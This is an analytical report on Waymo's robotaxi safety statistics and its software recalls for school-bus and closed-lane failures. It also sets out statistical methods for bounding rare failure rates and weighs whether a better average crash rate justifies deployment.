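### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimated traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human benchmark varies a lot by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

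The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's own rate counts each Waymo car in a crash, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's relative crash rate look almost twice as high as it is.

The researchers also correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. This raises the human injury crash figure by 47%. Without the correction, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers make no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

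The benchmark still does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it describes actual traffic rather than a careful driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because no one knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

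Outside experts quoted by Waymo are positive. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute commented on an earlier update, covering 220 million miles, in an announcement by Waymo (2026). Flannagan said that the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions, and that significant attention went into making the comparison fair. David Zuby of IIHS praised Waymo for making its data public, which is more a judgment about openness than about the results. Peer-reviewed journals have also published the method, in papers covering up to 56.7 million miles.

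Waymo's low average crash rate is very unlikely to be an artefact of the benchmark. Even if the injury crash rate used for human drivers were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not claim that these figures show its cars are safe enough, but makes that claim in a separate safety case before it releases new software.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street.

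Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The prediction error led to a wrong planning decision. Waymo corrected the planning so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

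The corrected software reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries but said high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", as quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

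The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when buses pick up and drop off students. Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. But the district recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

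A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The software had not settled whether this was a school bus with active signals, so it sent the question to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

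On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars, to assess whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA says that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it has not yet determined what caused those later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total number of incidents is not public, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

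The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Most incidents came after the fix, but the period before it was short. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. The weekly number would have fallen by about two thirds.

### Closed lanes, flooded roads and an officer's signals

The freeway failures began in Phoenix in April 2026, when six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones without recognizing them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the entries to a failure to recognize the construction zone (perception), to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards (planning), or to both. By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new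 software meant to correct both problems.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

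California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers and equipment there, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get around police officers who were slowing freeway traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere.

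On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One is for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed freeway lanes, according to its report, which again points to perception and planning. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of affected cars at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and has no final remedy yet.

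The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This suggests that the car's perception failed or that its software did not retain the instruction while the officer was hidden. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November. It described both recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

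A recall in May 2026 involved a clearer planning fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service. This measure, like the suspension of freeway trips, protects people immediately by excluding a situation from the operating conditions, but it leaves the software fault for Waymo to correct later.

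### Why the average barely moves

None of the closed-lane or school-bus events described in the recall filings affects Waymo's crash statistics. The closed-lane events happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes, and the school-bus events were illegal passes in which the car hit no one, so they don't count as crashes.

Even a situation that does cause crashes can have little effect on the average. Let r be the usual crash rate, s the share of miles that a dangerous situation makes up, and k the number of times by which its crash rate exceeds the usual one. The overall rate is

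(1 − s)·r + s·k·r = r·[1 + s(k − 1)].

If a situation makes up 0.1% of miles and has 100 times the usual crash rate, it raises the overall crash rate by only about 10%.

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles overall, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If Waymo's driving included such a situation, its rate would be 61 in that situation and 0.61 elsewhere. Assuming that human drivers had their ordinary rate there, Waymo's injury crash rate in that situation would be 16 times the human rate, even though its overall rate was 82% lower. Eliminating the excess risk there would raise this overall advantage only from 82% to 84%.

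This weakens one of Waymo's arguments, which is that its cars' crash rates would not be so much lower if they could not handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. The argument is convincing for common situations such as intersections, where the cars have prevented hundreds of injury crashes, but a low overall crash rate is little evidence of how the cars handle a situation that makes up a thousandth of their driving.

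### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of failure. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of such a record is e^(−λn). At λ = 3/n, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. It lists the reduction in each city as 100%, but the bounds on those estimates differ widely.

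| Driving without a serious-injury crash | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Imagined situation, 0.1% of all Waymo miles | 0.27 | 11 | – |

Waymo's perfect record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that it is much safer than human drivers, but the same record in Atlanta would not, on its own, rule out a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers have.

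For the imagined situation, the bound is 1,000 times higher than it would be for the whole fleet with a clean record. It is more than 50 times the average human rate of 0.21. To lower it to the human average, Waymo would need 14 million miles in the situation without a serious crash, and therefore 14 billion miles in total. At its mid-2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week, driving that far would take almost 70 years.

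The real limits are worse because cars running the same software do not fail independently. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. If many cars running the same software encounter the same road layout, their trips provide much less evidence than the same number of trips in different places.

The software also changes. Waymo combines all releases in its statistics because splitting the data would make the comparison less precise, but a good record with earlier releases does not guarantee that the next one is as safe. The school-bus fault appeared with a single release, when the fleet already had a long record. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week on a release for six weeks without a serious crash, that record bounds the release's serious-crash rate at 0.125 per million miles overall, but only at 125 per million miles in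 a situation that makes up 0.1% of the miles driven.

Violations can give an earlier warning than collisions, as can the short following distances that the European Commission proposes to track. Austin's schools documented 19 illegal passings before any related collision occurred.

### The worst prior that fits what engineers know

Engineers have evidence besides miles driven, such as simulations and tests of a car's backup systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. When failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

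*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference as a remedy. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Gamma-minimax estimation treats a partly known prior in much the same way.

The main driving example uses the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The engineers aim for a car that is 100 times safer, and before road testing they are 90% confident that they have built one. How many miles must the car drive without a fatality before they can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers?

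Let p be the human rate, ε the target rate and θ the prior confidence of 90%. The worst prior puts all its probability on two values:

- With probability θ, the failure rate is exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the target.
- With probability 1 − θ, it is just above p. The car is then slightly worse than human drivers, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from a good one.

After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

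[θ/(1 − θ)] · e^((p − ε)n).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The engineers start at 90%, or 9 to 1, so the road record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. If they had started at only 10%, they would need 476 million miles. The 3/n bound, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million. Strong prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but a conservative assessor with weak evidence needs more miles than the 3/n bound requires.

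Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in this example, but the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that moves to a new city after driving 69 million fatality-free miles in the old one. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, it needs another 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version. A small doubt about whether old evidence still applies can therefore add millions of miles to the testing required, and a change in how a car predicts other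 road users is a good reason for such doubt.

The researchers warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. Suppose an assessor wants the highest expected fatality rate after 10 million clean miles, given the same 90% prior confidence. The worst prior then puts the remaining 10% on a rate almost ten times the human rate. A car that dangerous would raise the expected rate a lot, but the clean record makes such a car fairly improbable.

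This prior is cautious for its original purpose but too optimistic for judging whether the car is at least as safe as human drivers. It gives 96% confidence that the car is, while the correct worst-case prior for that question gives only 91%. An assessor who used the wrong prior would conclude that 10 million miles were enough when the car needs 69 million.

### Is a better average enough?

The case for deploying these cars is strong. Waymo estimates that, at its mid-2026 pace, its service prevents one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. Suspending the whole service until it had no known faults would put many passengers back into cars with human drivers, and some people would be seriously hurt.

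*The Enemy of Good*, a study by the research organization RAND, makes a general version of this argument. As Waymo summarizes it, the study compared deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm because people continue to get hurt during the wait. The argument is most convincing if cars improve at least as fast in service as they would in testing. Waymo's cars are already much safer than human drivers on average, so deploying them has a larger benefit than in RAND's cautious scenario.

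The main objection concerns who bears the remaining risk. A service might prevent 100 injuries to people in cars but cause five among children getting off school buses. Total injuries would fall by 95, but those five children would have been unharmed without the service, and neither they nor their parents agreed to the exchange. Construction workers are in a similar position when a car enters a closed lane. Even a low injury rate for pedestrians as a group could hide a higher risk for children, whom many detectors miss more often.

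Waymo's record does not show that such an exchange has happened. In its filings, Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane events of autumn 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a separate case from January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Still, the absence of injuries so far is weak evidence about rare situations.

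A regulator can partly reconcile the two sides by restricting the cars in one situation and allowing them elsewhere. A danger rare enough to be hidden in the average can be avoided with little loss of service, provided the cars can recognize it in advance. If it arises in 0.1% of miles, avoiding those miles reduces the service by about 0.1%. California's freeway restriction is broader than that, since most freeway miles have no closed lanes, but Waymo had not shown that its cars could reliably identify the closures.

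Austin's request is harder to judge. Stopping the cars whenever school buses are out would mostly prevent driving that involves no school bus, and human drivers would replace some of it. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January were not Waymo's. Before deciding on its recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no figures. A fair decision would need to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus, per encounter. Until those rates are available, the repeated violations after the fix are a good reason to keep the cars away from school bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times, as far as Waymo can without suspending the whole service.

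California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. To show at 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without a single entry, the same record a carmaker would need in the braking tests.
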